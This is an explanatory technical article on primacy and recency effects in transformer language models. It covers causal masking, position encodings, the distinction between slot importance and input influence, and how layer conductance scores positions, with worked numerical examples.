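# Primacy and recency effects in transformer language models: how importance is spread over input positions at each layer

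## Tokens, positions and layers in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a score to every possible next piece of text. The early, middle and late parts of the input affect these scores by different amounts. A primacy effect means that the beginning counts for more than the middle, and a recency effect means that the end does. This imbalance matters in practice for long inputs, where many models answer less accurately when the information they need is in the middle (the "lost in the middle" problem). Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, also measured the imbalance in windows of only ten words, a setting they chose to rule out task difficulty and long context as causes.

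Most large language models are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of similar layers. In a decoder-only transformer, each position in the text can use information only from itself and earlier positions, and the model's only task is to predict what comes next.

### From text to hidden states

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A rare word might take two or three tokens. A token's position is its place in the input, counted from the start of the window, the stretch of text that the model receives. If each word in the unfinished sentence "She left the harbour before the" is one token, "She" is at position 1 and "the" is at positions 3 and 6. Some researchers count in whole words instead and add up the pieces of each word.

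For each token the model looks up an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that it learned in training. The two copies of "the" have the same embedding. The first layer turns the six embeddings into six new vectors, and each later layer does the same with the vectors from the layer before it. The vector a layer produces at one position is called a hidden state. A model with twelve layers therefore produces 72 hidden states for this sentence, one for each position at each layer.

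The embedding at the last position encodes the word "the" and nothing about harbours or leaving. The model predicts the next word from this position, so the other words can affect the prediction only if something moves information from their positions to this one.

### Attention and the causal mask

That something is attention, the one part of a transformer in which positions exchange information. (The rest of each layer, a small feed-forward network, works on every position separately.) Attention begins by multiplying each hidden state by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. To find out how much position $i$ should take from position $j$, the layer compares the query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$:

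$$Z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{Z_{ij}}}{\sum_{r \le i} e^{Z_{ir}}} \ \text{ for } j \le i, \qquad A_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ for } j > i$$

Here $Z_{ij}$ is the raw score, $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The middle formula, the softmax, turns raw scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Position $i$ then receives the weighted average of the values. Suppose the first "the", at position 3, has raw scores of 1 with "She", 2 with "left" and 0 with itself. The weights are 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, so the value from "left" counts for two thirds of the average at position 3. A real layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

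The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions. In training, the model has to predict the next token at every position, and without the mask it could copy that token from the next position instead of learning to predict it.

Under the mask, position 1 can pass information to all six positions at every layer, while position 6 can pass it only to itself. This gap widens over successive layers, because information can also travel through other positions. Over two layers, there are six routes from position 1 to position 6, one for each position the information can occupy after the first layer. There are three routes from position 4 and one from position 6. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, treat the mask as a map of these routes, with one step per layer. They point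 out that every route stays open, because the softmax gives each permitted position a weight above zero.

### Residual connections and the score for the next token

A layer does not simply replace the hidden states it receives. It adds its output to them:

$$h_{\ell+1,\,s} = h_{\ell,\,s} + \text{(what layer } \ell+1 \text{ computes for position } s)$$

where $h_{\ell,s}$ is the hidden state at position $s$ after layer $\ell$. The path that carries the old hidden state past the layer unchanged is the residual connection. Because of it, the hidden state at position 6 after the first layer is still the vector for "the", plus whatever attention and the feed-forward network have contributed. Higher up, the same position holds a growing sum of its own token, material from earlier positions and the results of computation on both. So the place of a hidden state in the grid does not settle which words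 its contents came from.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a learned matrix. This gives one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If "storm" has a logit of 14 and "sun" a logit of 12, "storm" is about 7.4 times as probable, because $e^{14-12} \approx 7.4$.

The model computes this score from the top-layer hidden state at position 6 alone. It also computes top-layer hidden states for positions 1 to 5, but those don't affect its prediction of the seventh token. Anything "harbour" contributes to the score for "storm" must therefore reach position 6 through attention in some layer. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) reports a matching result from a gradient-based measure of importance on ten-word windows. At the last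 layer, the token just before the prediction received all of the importance, with the other tokens close to zero.

### How a model represents word order

Without a causal mask or position encoding, attention would not depend on the order of the tokens. Both copies of "the" would have the same query, compare it with the same keys and receive the same average, so they would stay identical through every layer. The causal mask alone makes them differ, because position 3 averages over three positions and position 6 over six. Most models also include an explicit position encoding.

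Learned absolute position embeddings, the oldest of the common schemes, give each position its own vector. The model learns these vectors in training and adds them to the token embeddings once, before the first layer, so the first layer receives different vectors for "the" at position 3 and "the" at position 6. The model has no vectors for positions beyond the maximum length its designers set. Rahimi and colleagues studied two models of this type, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

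Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, works inside the attention of each layer. It splits every query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For one pair, with a rotation of $\theta$ per position, the contribution to the raw score is

$$|q_i|\,|k_j| \cos\big(\varphi + (i-j)\,\theta\big)$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two arrows before the rotation. Only the distance $i-j$ enters the formula. Positions 6 and 4 therefore stand in the same relation as positions 106 and 104. Different pairs turn at different speeds, which lets some of them register small distances and others large ones. Microsoft's Phi-2 and Meta's Llama-3-8B, the other two models in the study by Rahimi and colleagues, use RoPE.

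ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", is designed to favour recent tokens. It leaves the queries and keys unchanged and subtracts a penalty of $m(i-j)$ from the raw score, where $m$ is a fixed slope. With a slope of 0.5 and a query at position 6, the score for "harbour", two places back, falls by 1, and the score for "She", five places back, falls by 2.5. These penalties multiply the two tokens' attention weights by 0.37 and 0.08 before the softmax normalises them.

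According to Wu and colleagues, RoPE also weakens attention as distance grows within a single layer, though less directly. Both schemes counteract the causal mask, which increasingly favours early positions as layers accumulate. A transformer's design can therefore favour either end of its input, and it is not obvious from the architecture alone which effect is stronger at a given layer.

### Primacy and recency in human memory

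The terms "primacy" and "recency" come from psychology. In *Association* (1896), Mary Whiton Calkins listed them with frequency and vividness among the conditions that make one idea call up another. Calkins showed people a series of colours, each followed by a numeral, and then asked which numeral each colour brought to mind. In series of seven pairs, people recalled the numeral from the last pair in 53.7% of cases, and a numeral that had followed the same colour earlier in only 25.7%. Primacy had a weaker effect, and in long series it helped only some people. Calkins suspected that people who memorise a whole list remember its first item because they keep going back to it.

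Later psychologists mostly studied free recall, in which people read or hear a list of words and then name as many as they can, in any order. The chance of recalling a word forms a U when plotted against the word's position in the list. This curve is called the serial position effect. In *Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall*, Rundus and Atkinson (1969) call the high recall of words from the beginning the "primacy effect" and the high recall of the last words the "recency effect". The size of the serial position effect depends on the task. In *The Atkinson-Shiffrin model is ill-defined*, Tarnow calculated from Bennet Murdock's 1962 data that people recalled the first word between 1.5 and 3.5 times as often as the worst-remembered word in the middle.

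In *An Analysis of Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall*, Rundus (1970) tape-recorded 25 Stanford students as they studied lists of 20 unrelated nouns. The students saw one word every five seconds and were asked to study by repeating words from the list aloud. Afterwards they had two minutes to write down the words they remembered, and they recalled 11.1 on average. They had repeated the first word during an average of 7.5 of the 20 five-second intervals, and the last word during only one. Yet they recalled the last word with a probability of 0.96, the same as for any other word they were still repeating when the list ended.

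Rundus explained each end of the curve separately. The last words are still in a short-term store when the test begins, and the first words have been rehearsed more, which leaves a stronger long-term trace. The evidence for rehearsal is good. When students had rehearsed words equally often, they recalled those from the first four positions no better than those from the middle. When Rundus and two colleagues told people to repeat only the word on display, the primacy effect shrank sharply, though a little of it remained, and recency did not change. The evidence for the short-term store comes from other groups' experiments, in which a mathematics task between the list and the test eliminated recency and left primacy almost unchanged.

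*Serial Position Functions in General Knowledge* describes a later finding that recency in people returns if a distracting task follows every word in the list, including the last. A short-term store cannot easily explain this, because the final distraction would have emptied it. Primacy and recency also appear in lists that last a few hundred milliseconds and in memories that span years, which makes a single store with a fixed capacity a less convincing cause.

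### The same pattern from different causes

None of this automatically applies to a transformer. The students saw the words one at a time and had to keep them in mind. A transformer with a ten-word window has all ten embeddings available in the same computation and does not rehearse the earlier ones. In a model, "primacy" and "recency" describe the shape of a curve and don't explain what causes it.

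Researchers do not agree on that reason. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) argues that a transformer gets information about token order only from its position encodings, so any primacy must come from the statistics of the training data or the design of the task. Wu and colleagues trace primacy to the causal mask, which favours early tokens regardless of their content. The mask does provide information about order, as the two copies of "the" show, so primacy need not come from the data or the task. Training could still strengthen or weaken the mask's effect.

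Models without attention can also show primacy and recency effects, but through different mechanisms. Mamba, a state-space model, processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing positions with one another. Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, gave such models lists of 8 to 128 short facts of the form "Mike likes Sara" and asked for one of them. Accuracy was high for facts at the beginning and end of the list and lower in between. Recency arose because older inputs fade from the summary with every step. Primacy depended on a small set of channels that retain early input. When the researchers blocked the first fact from entering those channels, recall of that fact dropped sharply, whereas blocking the same number of randomly chosen channels made little difference.

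The curves also plot different quantities. Psychologists count the words that people remember, and Airlangga and colleagues count correct answers. Rahimi and colleagues estimate how much each position contributes to the logit of the next token, a quantity that exists at every layer and has no obvious human counterpart. In the example sentence, position 6 starts with information about only "the", but after the last layer the prediction depends on that position alone, so the contributions have to shift somewhere between the first layer and the last.

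## Two meanings of a position's importance at a layer

"The importance of position 1 at layer 8" can mean the importance of the hidden state at position 1 after layer 8, or the importance of the token that entered the model at position 1, whose information has spread to other positions by then. Within the same network, one can rise from layer to layer while the other falls.

### Slot importance and input influence

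Slot importance is how much a position's hidden state after a given layer contributes to the prediction. Rahimi and colleagues estimate it with layer conductance, a gradient-based score that they describe as the importance of the "spatial slot" a token occupies at a layer. The word "slot" is useful because it refers to the position without specifying what the position contains.

Input influence is how much the original token at a position affects a later hidden state or the final prediction. Wu and colleagues study it as the share of each hidden state that comes from each input token.

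The two meanings differ because a hidden state can contain information from tokens other than its own. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied this mixing in BERT, an older transformer without a causal mask. They measured how strongly each hidden state responds to small changes in each input token and converted the responses into shares. The token at the same position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the twelfth and last layer, where some other token had a larger share in 30% of cases. Even so, a linear map recovered the original token from 93% of the last-layer hidden states, so a token can remain identifiable when it supplies only a small part of the mixture. Brunner and colleagues criticise studies that add up the attention to one position over several layers, because that position may hold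 a different mixture at each layer.

*Telling BERT's full story* (2020) makes an early version of this distinction. For each attention head, it scores the hidden states that enter the head and, separately, the original tokens. Both sets of scores explain the output of a single head, whereas slot importance concerns the whole model's prediction.

Exact definitions are easiest if each layer mixes the positions in fixed proportions. Let $R^{(\ell)}_{ij}$ be the share of the new hidden state at position $i$ that layer $\ell$ takes from the old hidden state at position $j$. For a network with $T$ layers that predicts from the last position, and tokens of equal value, define

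$$s^{(\ell)} = \text{last row of } R^{(T)} R^{(T-1)} \cdots R^{(\ell+1)}, \qquad p^{(\ell)} = \text{last row of } R^{(\ell)} R^{(\ell-1)} \cdots R^{(1)}$$

The vector $s^{(\ell)}$ lists the slot importance of each position after layer $\ell$ and depends only on the layers above. The vector $p^{(\ell)}$ lists the influence of each input token on the last position's hidden state after layer $\ell$ and depends only on the layers below. Both $s$ after the top layer and $p$ at the input equal $(0, \dots, 0, 1)$, because there are no layers to multiply.

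*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout, a method that can estimate the proportions in a real model from its attention weights. It sets $R = \tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}I$, where $A$ is the attention matrix and the identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection. A rollout can be computed between any two layers, so the same method can estimate both quantities.

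### An example with three tokens and two layers

Suppose a network of two identical layers reads the three tokens "She left the" and predicts from position 3. In each layer, every position keeps half of its hidden state and replaces the other half with the plain average of the hidden states at all positions up to and including its own. The three tokens have equal value, so only the mixing proportions matter. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) uses layers of this kind to model an untrained transformer, in which queries and keys are still random and attention spreads evenly over the permitted positions.

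For position 3, the average gives each position a weight of 1/3, which halving turns into 1/6. Position 3 also keeps half of its own hidden state, so its own weight is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. The same calculation for the other positions gives

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 3/4 & 0 \\ 1/6 & 1/6 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Over two layers, the share of each token in the final hidden state is a sum over routes. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes out a sum of this form for a small two-layer case. "She" can reach position 3 in three ways:

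- It stays at position 1 in the first layer and moves to position 3 in the second, which contributes 1 × 1/6 = 12/72.
- It moves to position 2 and then to position 3, which contributes 1/4 × 1/6 = 3/72.
- It moves to position 3 in the first layer and stays there, which contributes 1/6 × 2/3 = 8/72.

These add up to 23/72. "Left" has two routes, worth 9/72 and 8/72, and "the" has one, worth 32/72. The table below shows where these contributions are after the first layer, in units of 1/72.

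| Token | At position 1 | At position 2 | At position 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She" | 12 | 3 | 8 | 23 |
| "left" | 0 | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| "the" | 0 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 48 | 72 |

The row totals are the influence of each token on the prediction. The column totals, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, are the slot importance of each position after the first layer. The column for position 3 also shows that its hidden state at that stage contains 8 parts "She", 8 parts "left" and 32 parts "the". *DePass* (2025) describes how to get a comparable breakdown from a real transformer. The method splits every hidden state into one part for each input token and carries the parts through the layers, so that they add up to the logit at the end.

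Over the whole network, the two quantities develop as follows.

| Stage | Slot importance of positions 1, 2 and 3 | Influence of tokens 1, 2 and 3 on the hidden state at position 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 | 0, 0, 1 |
| After layer 1 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 |
| After layer 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 |

The slot importance of position 1 falls from 0.32 to 0, while the share of "She" in the hidden state at position 3 rises from 0 to 0.32. "She" accounts for 23/72 of the prediction throughout, but its contribution starts at position 1 and ends entirely at position 3.

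The columns are exact mirror images only because the two layers are identical. With different layers, the two entries in the middle row could differ. The slot importance at the input would still equal the input influence on the final hidden state, because each position there holds only its own token.

### Why the causal mask moves slot importance towards late positions

The fall in the slot importance of position 1 does not depend on the particular weights in the example. Suppose that all mixing weights are non-negative, that each row of $R^{(\ell)}$ sums to one, and that the causal mask sets $R^{(\ell)}_{ij} = 0$ whenever $j > i$. Let $S_\ell(k)$ be the total slot importance of the first $k$ positions after layer $\ell$. By definition $s^{(\ell-1)} = s^{(\ell)} R^{(\ell)}$, and therefore

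$$S_{\ell-1}(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s^{(\ell)}_i \sum_{j=1}^{k} R^{(\ell)}_{ij}$$

For a position $i \le k$, the mask confines all the weight in row $i$ to positions within the first $k$, so the inner sum is 1. For a position $i > k$, the inner sum is at least 0. This gives

$$S_{\ell-1}(k) = S_\ell(k) + \sum_{i>k} s^{(\ell)}_i \sum_{j \le k} R^{(\ell)}_{ij} \;\ge\; S_\ell(k)$$

The mask blocks contributions from later positions to earlier ones, so the slot importance of any early stretch falls or stays equal with each layer. The stretch loses the amount that moves to later positions in that layer. In the example, position 1 loses 3/72 to position 2 and 8/72 to position 3 in the first layer, and the remaining 12/72 in the second.

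The result holds for every causal attention pattern that meets these conditions, whether a layer attends almost entirely to the nearest token or mostly to the first token. The two differ in how fast slot importance moves towards the end.

The proof also does not require the model to predict from the last position only. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, start from a loss averaged over the predictions at all positions and trace its sensitivity backwards through the layers. In the three-token network, weighting all three predictions equally changes the slot importance to (0.59, 0.27, 0.15) at the input, (0.47, 0.31, 0.22) after the first layer and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) after the second. The early share still falls, but the last position no longer holds all the importance after the second layer.

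The mask alone does not guarantee that the early share of input influence grows with depth. Suppose position 3 copies "She" from position 1 in the first layer and then "left" from position 2 in the second, while positions 1 and 2 keep their own tokens. The share of "She" in the hidden state at position 3 goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) proves that the early share of input influence can only grow with depth if, in every layer, later positions never give more total weight to an early stretch than earlier positions do. The copying network violates this condition in its first layer, where position 3 attends only to position 1 while position 2 attends only to itself. Its slot importance still follows the rule that the early share never grows with depth, since the first two positions together have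 a share of 1 at the input, 1 after the first layer and 0 after the second.

### Assumptions that real models break

Keeping exactly half of each hidden state simplifies the proof, but the proof also holds when the proportions differ between layers and between positions, as they do in real models. Real layers add their output to the hidden state, so the effective proportions depend on the sizes of the output and the hidden state.

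The sizes can be very unequal. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) finds that in Llama and Qwen models, some components of a few tokens' hidden states grow to values several orders of magnitude above the usual range. One or two sublayers near the bottom of the network add these values, the residual connections carry them through the middle layers, and sublayers near the top cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. The sublayers in between typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to the affected components. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that activations at the first token are hundreds or even thousands of times as large as those at other tokens.

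When hidden states are unequal, a position's mixing weight no longer equals its contribution. If "She" has a value of 10 in the example and the other two tokens keep a value of 1, position 1's slot importance starts much higher, at 0.82 at the input, but still falls to 0.43 after the first layer and 0 after the second. The proof still holds for contributions of unequal size as long as none of them is negative.

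A large hidden state is not necessarily important. The models that Sun and colleagues studied rescale every hidden state to a standard length before computing attention, so a hidden state a thousand times longer than its neighbours doesn't pass on a thousand times as much.

Negative contributions are a more serious problem for the proof. Attention weights are always positive, but the vectors they multiply can point in opposite directions and partly cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, score what position $j$ adds to an attention output at position $i$ as

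$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $\tilde v_j$ is the value vector from position $j$ after the layer's output matrix, and $o_i$ is the resulting output. The scores sum to one, but a score is negative when the value vector points against the output. They report that value vectors from the first token tend to point against those from the other tokens.

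Negative weights can make slot importance rise with depth, which the proof rules out for non-negative weights. If the example's second-layer weights for position 3 were −0.2, 0.2 and 1, the slot importance of position 1 would be −0.2 after the first layer and 0 after the second. The values would also no longer be shares in the ordinary sense, since some could exceed 1.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested their score on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They set the value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero and measured how much worse the models predicted text. Predictions worsened more when they chose the tokens by contribution weight than by attention weight. This is good evidence that the geometry of the vectors matters. It is weaker evidence about negative signs, because they ranked the tokens by the absolute size of the score and excluded attention sinks from the main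 test. A contribution that opposes one layer's output may also raise the logit of the predicted token.

Fixing the mixing weights also leaves out the effect of a token's key. Changing "She" changes its key, which can alter how much position 3 attends to "left". An early token can lower the logit in this way even if its own value vector would raise it. The proof therefore establishes a default direction for slot importance, but we need measurements to tell whether a trained model follows it.

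### "Deeper layers favour early tokens" and "recency grows with depth"

Published results seem to disagree about whether deeper layers favour earlier or later positions. Wu and colleagues prove that, in a network with causal attention and no residual connections, the first token's share of every hidden state approaches 1 as layers are added. Rahimi and colleagues found that recency increased with depth in all four of their models, though they summarise the theoretical work as showing that causal masking and residual connections bias deeper layers towards earlier positions.

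Rahimi and colleagues point out that attention rollout tracks how information moves, not what contributes to the prediction. The criticism is fair, but the opposite trends don't depend on that difference. The three-token example produces both trends from the same matrices, without any gradients. As $\ell$ increases, a rollout from the top layer down to layer $\ell$ shifts weight towards late positions, while a rollout from layer $\ell$ down to the input shifts weight towards early tokens.

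Wu and colleagues' theorem describes what deep hidden states contain, while Rahimi and colleagues measured which hidden states the prediction depends on. In the example, the prediction comes to depend entirely on position 3, while the hidden state there takes in more and more information from "She". Late positions can gain slot importance because they have collected information from early ones.

"Deeper" can also mean either a higher layer in one network or a network with more layers. Wu and colleagues' experiments compare networks of different depths. In the three-token network, "She" would have an influence of 0.17 on the prediction with one layer and 0.32 with two. Adding a layer to this network shifts input influence towards the beginning, even though slot importance shifts towards the end from one layer to the next.

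Abnar and Zuidema anticipated part of this in 2020. Their experiments used models without a causal mask, but they warned that in a decoder, rollout would be biased towards the initial tokens. They recommended correcting for the number of positions that each token can attend to. This correction may help in comparing tokens on equal terms, but it would hide a real effect in the three-token network, where "She" supplies 23/72 of the output.

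A rise in recency at higher layers is not evidence that a model has stopped using the beginning of its input. Removing "She" from the example input takes away 23/72 of the final sum. Removing the hidden state at position 1 after the first layer takes away only 12/72, because the other 11/72 has already moved to positions 2 and 3. Removing it after the second layer does not change the sum.

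## How layer conductance scores a position

To measure a position's importance with layer conductance, researchers change the model's input in small steps from an empty input to the real one and calculate how much of the resulting change in the logit passes through each hidden state. The method extends integrated gradients, which scores only the input.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when one number in the input changes slightly. A simple way to score that number is to multiply it by its gradient, but this can fail. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ scores zero, even though changing $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

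Their solution is to average the gradient over a range of inputs. They first choose a baseline $x'$, an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image for an image model. They then follow the straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$. The points on this line are $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The integrated gradient of the $i$-th input number is

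$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the model's output. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the distance that $x_i$ travels. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output.

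With several inputs, the scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. When $\alpha$ grows by a small amount $d\alpha$, the output changes by $\sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x_i - x'_i)\,d\alpha$. Adding up these changes along the whole line gives both the total change in the output and the sum of the scores.

For example, the function $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1(x_1 + x_2)$ rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 3 at the input (1, 2). On the straight line between them, $x_1 = \alpha$ and $x_2 = 2\alpha$, with $\alpha$ going from 0 to 1, so the two gradients are $2x_1 + x_2 = 4\alpha$ and $x_1 = \alpha$. Their averages are 2 and 1/2. Multiplying these by the distances 1 and 2 gives scores of 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, which add up to 3. Using only the gradients at the input would give scores of 4 and 2, which add up to 6, twice the actual change.

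### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to the units inside a network, the individual numbers that make up its hidden states. The chain rule splits the gradient for an input into one term for each unit of a layer. The conductance of a unit $y$ keeps only the term for $y$ and adds it up over all the inputs:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

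The first derivative measures how the output responds to $y$, and the second measures how $y$ responds to the input. Conductance also satisfies completeness, so the conductances of all the units in a layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

An earlier measure, internal influence, leaves out the derivative of $y$ with respect to the input $x$, so it can get the sign wrong. Suppose $y = -x$ and the output equals $y$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output falls by 1. Internal influence gives $y$ a score of +1, and conductance gives it −1.

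Dhamdhere and colleagues also tested conductance on an image-recognition network. They removed filters, which are groups of related units, one at a time and measured how much the predicted label's score fell. Across 100 images, the fall correlated with conductance at 0.79 and with internal influence at 0.49. The correlation with gradient times activation was higher, at 0.92, though they argue that removing one filter at a time artificially favours that measure.

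They stopped at 100 images because conductance was slow to compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a shortcut. By the chain rule, the sum over inputs is simply the rate at which $y$ changes along the line:

$$\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = \frac{dy}{d\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{Cond}^y = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

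A program can compute layer conductance by following the hidden layer's activations $y$ as the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its real value, multiplying each small change in $y$ by the gradient at that point, and adding up the products. This is integrated gradients on the hidden layer, except that $y$ usually follows a curved path.

### The score for one hidden state

The score of a hidden state is the sum of the conductances of its units. In the revised version of their paper, Rahimi and colleagues define it for one position at one layer. In the notation used here, the score is

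$$C_\ell(s) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{\ell,s}}\cdot\frac{d h_{\ell,s}}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Here $f$ is the logit of the predicted next token, and $h_{\ell,s}$ is the hidden state at position $s$ after layer $\ell$ when the input is $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. The input $x$ consists of the token embeddings in the window, which are all zero in the baseline $x'$. Both factors in the integral are vectors with one entry per unit, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

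In the three-token network of the previous section, this score equals the slot importance because the gradient for position $i$ is the constant $s^{(\ell)}_i$ and every hidden state rises from 0 to 1. In a real transformer, the attention weights also change along the line, so the gradient includes the effects of queries and keys, which do not appear in the proof for fixed mixing weights.

### The two fixed ends

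The function $x_1(x_1 + x_2)$ can also be written as a small network with two positions and two layers. The first layer outputs $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 = x_1 + x_2$. The second layer leaves position 1 unchanged and replaces the value at position 2 with $h_1 h_2$, which is the network's output. Neither layer passes anything from position 2 to position 1, so the network is consistent with causal masking.

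On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 2), $h_1 = \alpha$ and $h_2 = 3\alpha$. The gradient of the output with respect to $h_1$ is $h_2 = 3\alpha$, and $h_1$ grows at a rate of 1, so position 1 scores 1.5. The gradient with respect to $h_2$ is $h_1 = \alpha$, and $h_2$ grows at a rate of 3, so position 2 also scores 1.5.

| Stage | Position 1 | Position 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
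| After layer 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The first and last rows follow rules that hold for any decoder-only transformer. At the input, the vector at position $s$ is the embedding itself, which changes at the constant rate $x_s - x'_s$. This rate can move outside the integral:

$$C_0(s) = (x_s - x'_s)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_s}\,d\alpha$$

The result is the integrated gradient of token $s$, summed over the entries of its embedding. Learned position embeddings do not affect the rate if they stay constant along the line.

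After the last layer $L$, the logit depends only on the last position, so the gradient $\partial f/\partial h_{L,s}$ and the score are zero for every earlier position. By completeness, the last position's score equals the full change in the logit, $f(x) - f(x')$.

Rahimi and colleagues report that in the final layer of each model, all the importance is on the last token. This is a useful check on their code but not a finding about the models, because an untrained transformer would give the same result with any baseline, as long as the change in the logit is not zero, so only the layers below the last can show how models differ.

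### The formula in the paper's first version

The first version of the paper defined the conductance of a layer with respect to an input token $s$:

$$\int_0^1 \Big(\sum_{y \in N_\ell}\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_s}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\Big)\cdot(x_s - x'_s)\,d\alpha$$

where $N_\ell$ is the set of all units in layer $\ell$. In this formula $s$ refers to a token fed into the model, and the sum covers the units at every position in the layer. By the chain rule, the sum equals $\partial f/\partial x_s$, which does not depend on $\ell$. The score is then the integrated gradient of token $s$ at every depth, and a model with 32 layers would have 32 identical profiles.

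The two-position network shows how the formulas differ. The table breaks down the network's output of 3 by input and by the position each part passes through after the first layer.

| Input | Through position 1 | Through position 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The first version's formula gives the row totals, which are 2 and 1 after every layer, while the revised formula gives the column totals, which change from layer to layer.

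The profiles in the first version already differed between layers, so they cannot have come from the formula printed there. Rahimi and colleagues computed them with Captum, an open-source library for explaining neural networks. Its layer conductance function returns one score for each hidden unit, summed over all inputs, and according to its documentation, a breakdown by input requires a different function. The researchers had therefore measured slot importance from the start, and the revised formula describes what they measured. The first version explains the scores as showing how strongly information "from each input word" contributes through each layer, which would fit input influence instead.

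The chain-rule argument applies only if $N_\ell$ includes every path through the layer. In a transformer, $N_\ell$ must therefore be the full hidden state after the residual addition. If it contained only the attention output, the sum would miss whatever passes through the residual connection, and the first formula could give different values at different depths. Even then, the formula would not normally assign all the importance to the last token at the final layer, because earlier tokens also affect the hidden state there.

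### The choice of baseline

Every score depends on the baseline, and researchers disagree about the right one for text. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding. They concede that it doesn't correspond to any valid text, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents the extreme case of an unimportant word. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) suggested, after finding no clear pattern in integrated gradients, that a zero baseline does not suit word embeddings.

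For models like BERT, the mask token is a natural alternative, because the model learns to treat it as a missing word. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) prefers it to the padding token, whose untrained embedding may lie close to some words and far from others. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compares the two by the model's output at the baseline, which should be close to zero. With 25 tokens, the output was 0.05 for masks and 0.80 for padding. With a single token, both outputs were about 1.4, so masks can also fail this test on very short inputs. The test is also less informative for a logit, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

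GPT-2 and the other models that Rahimi and colleagues studied have no mask token. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out that models trained only on next-token prediction never learn a representation of an absent token, and that zero embeddings lie outside their training data. The criticism is sound, though the researchers' company, Guide Labs, promotes its own model that does learn such a representation.

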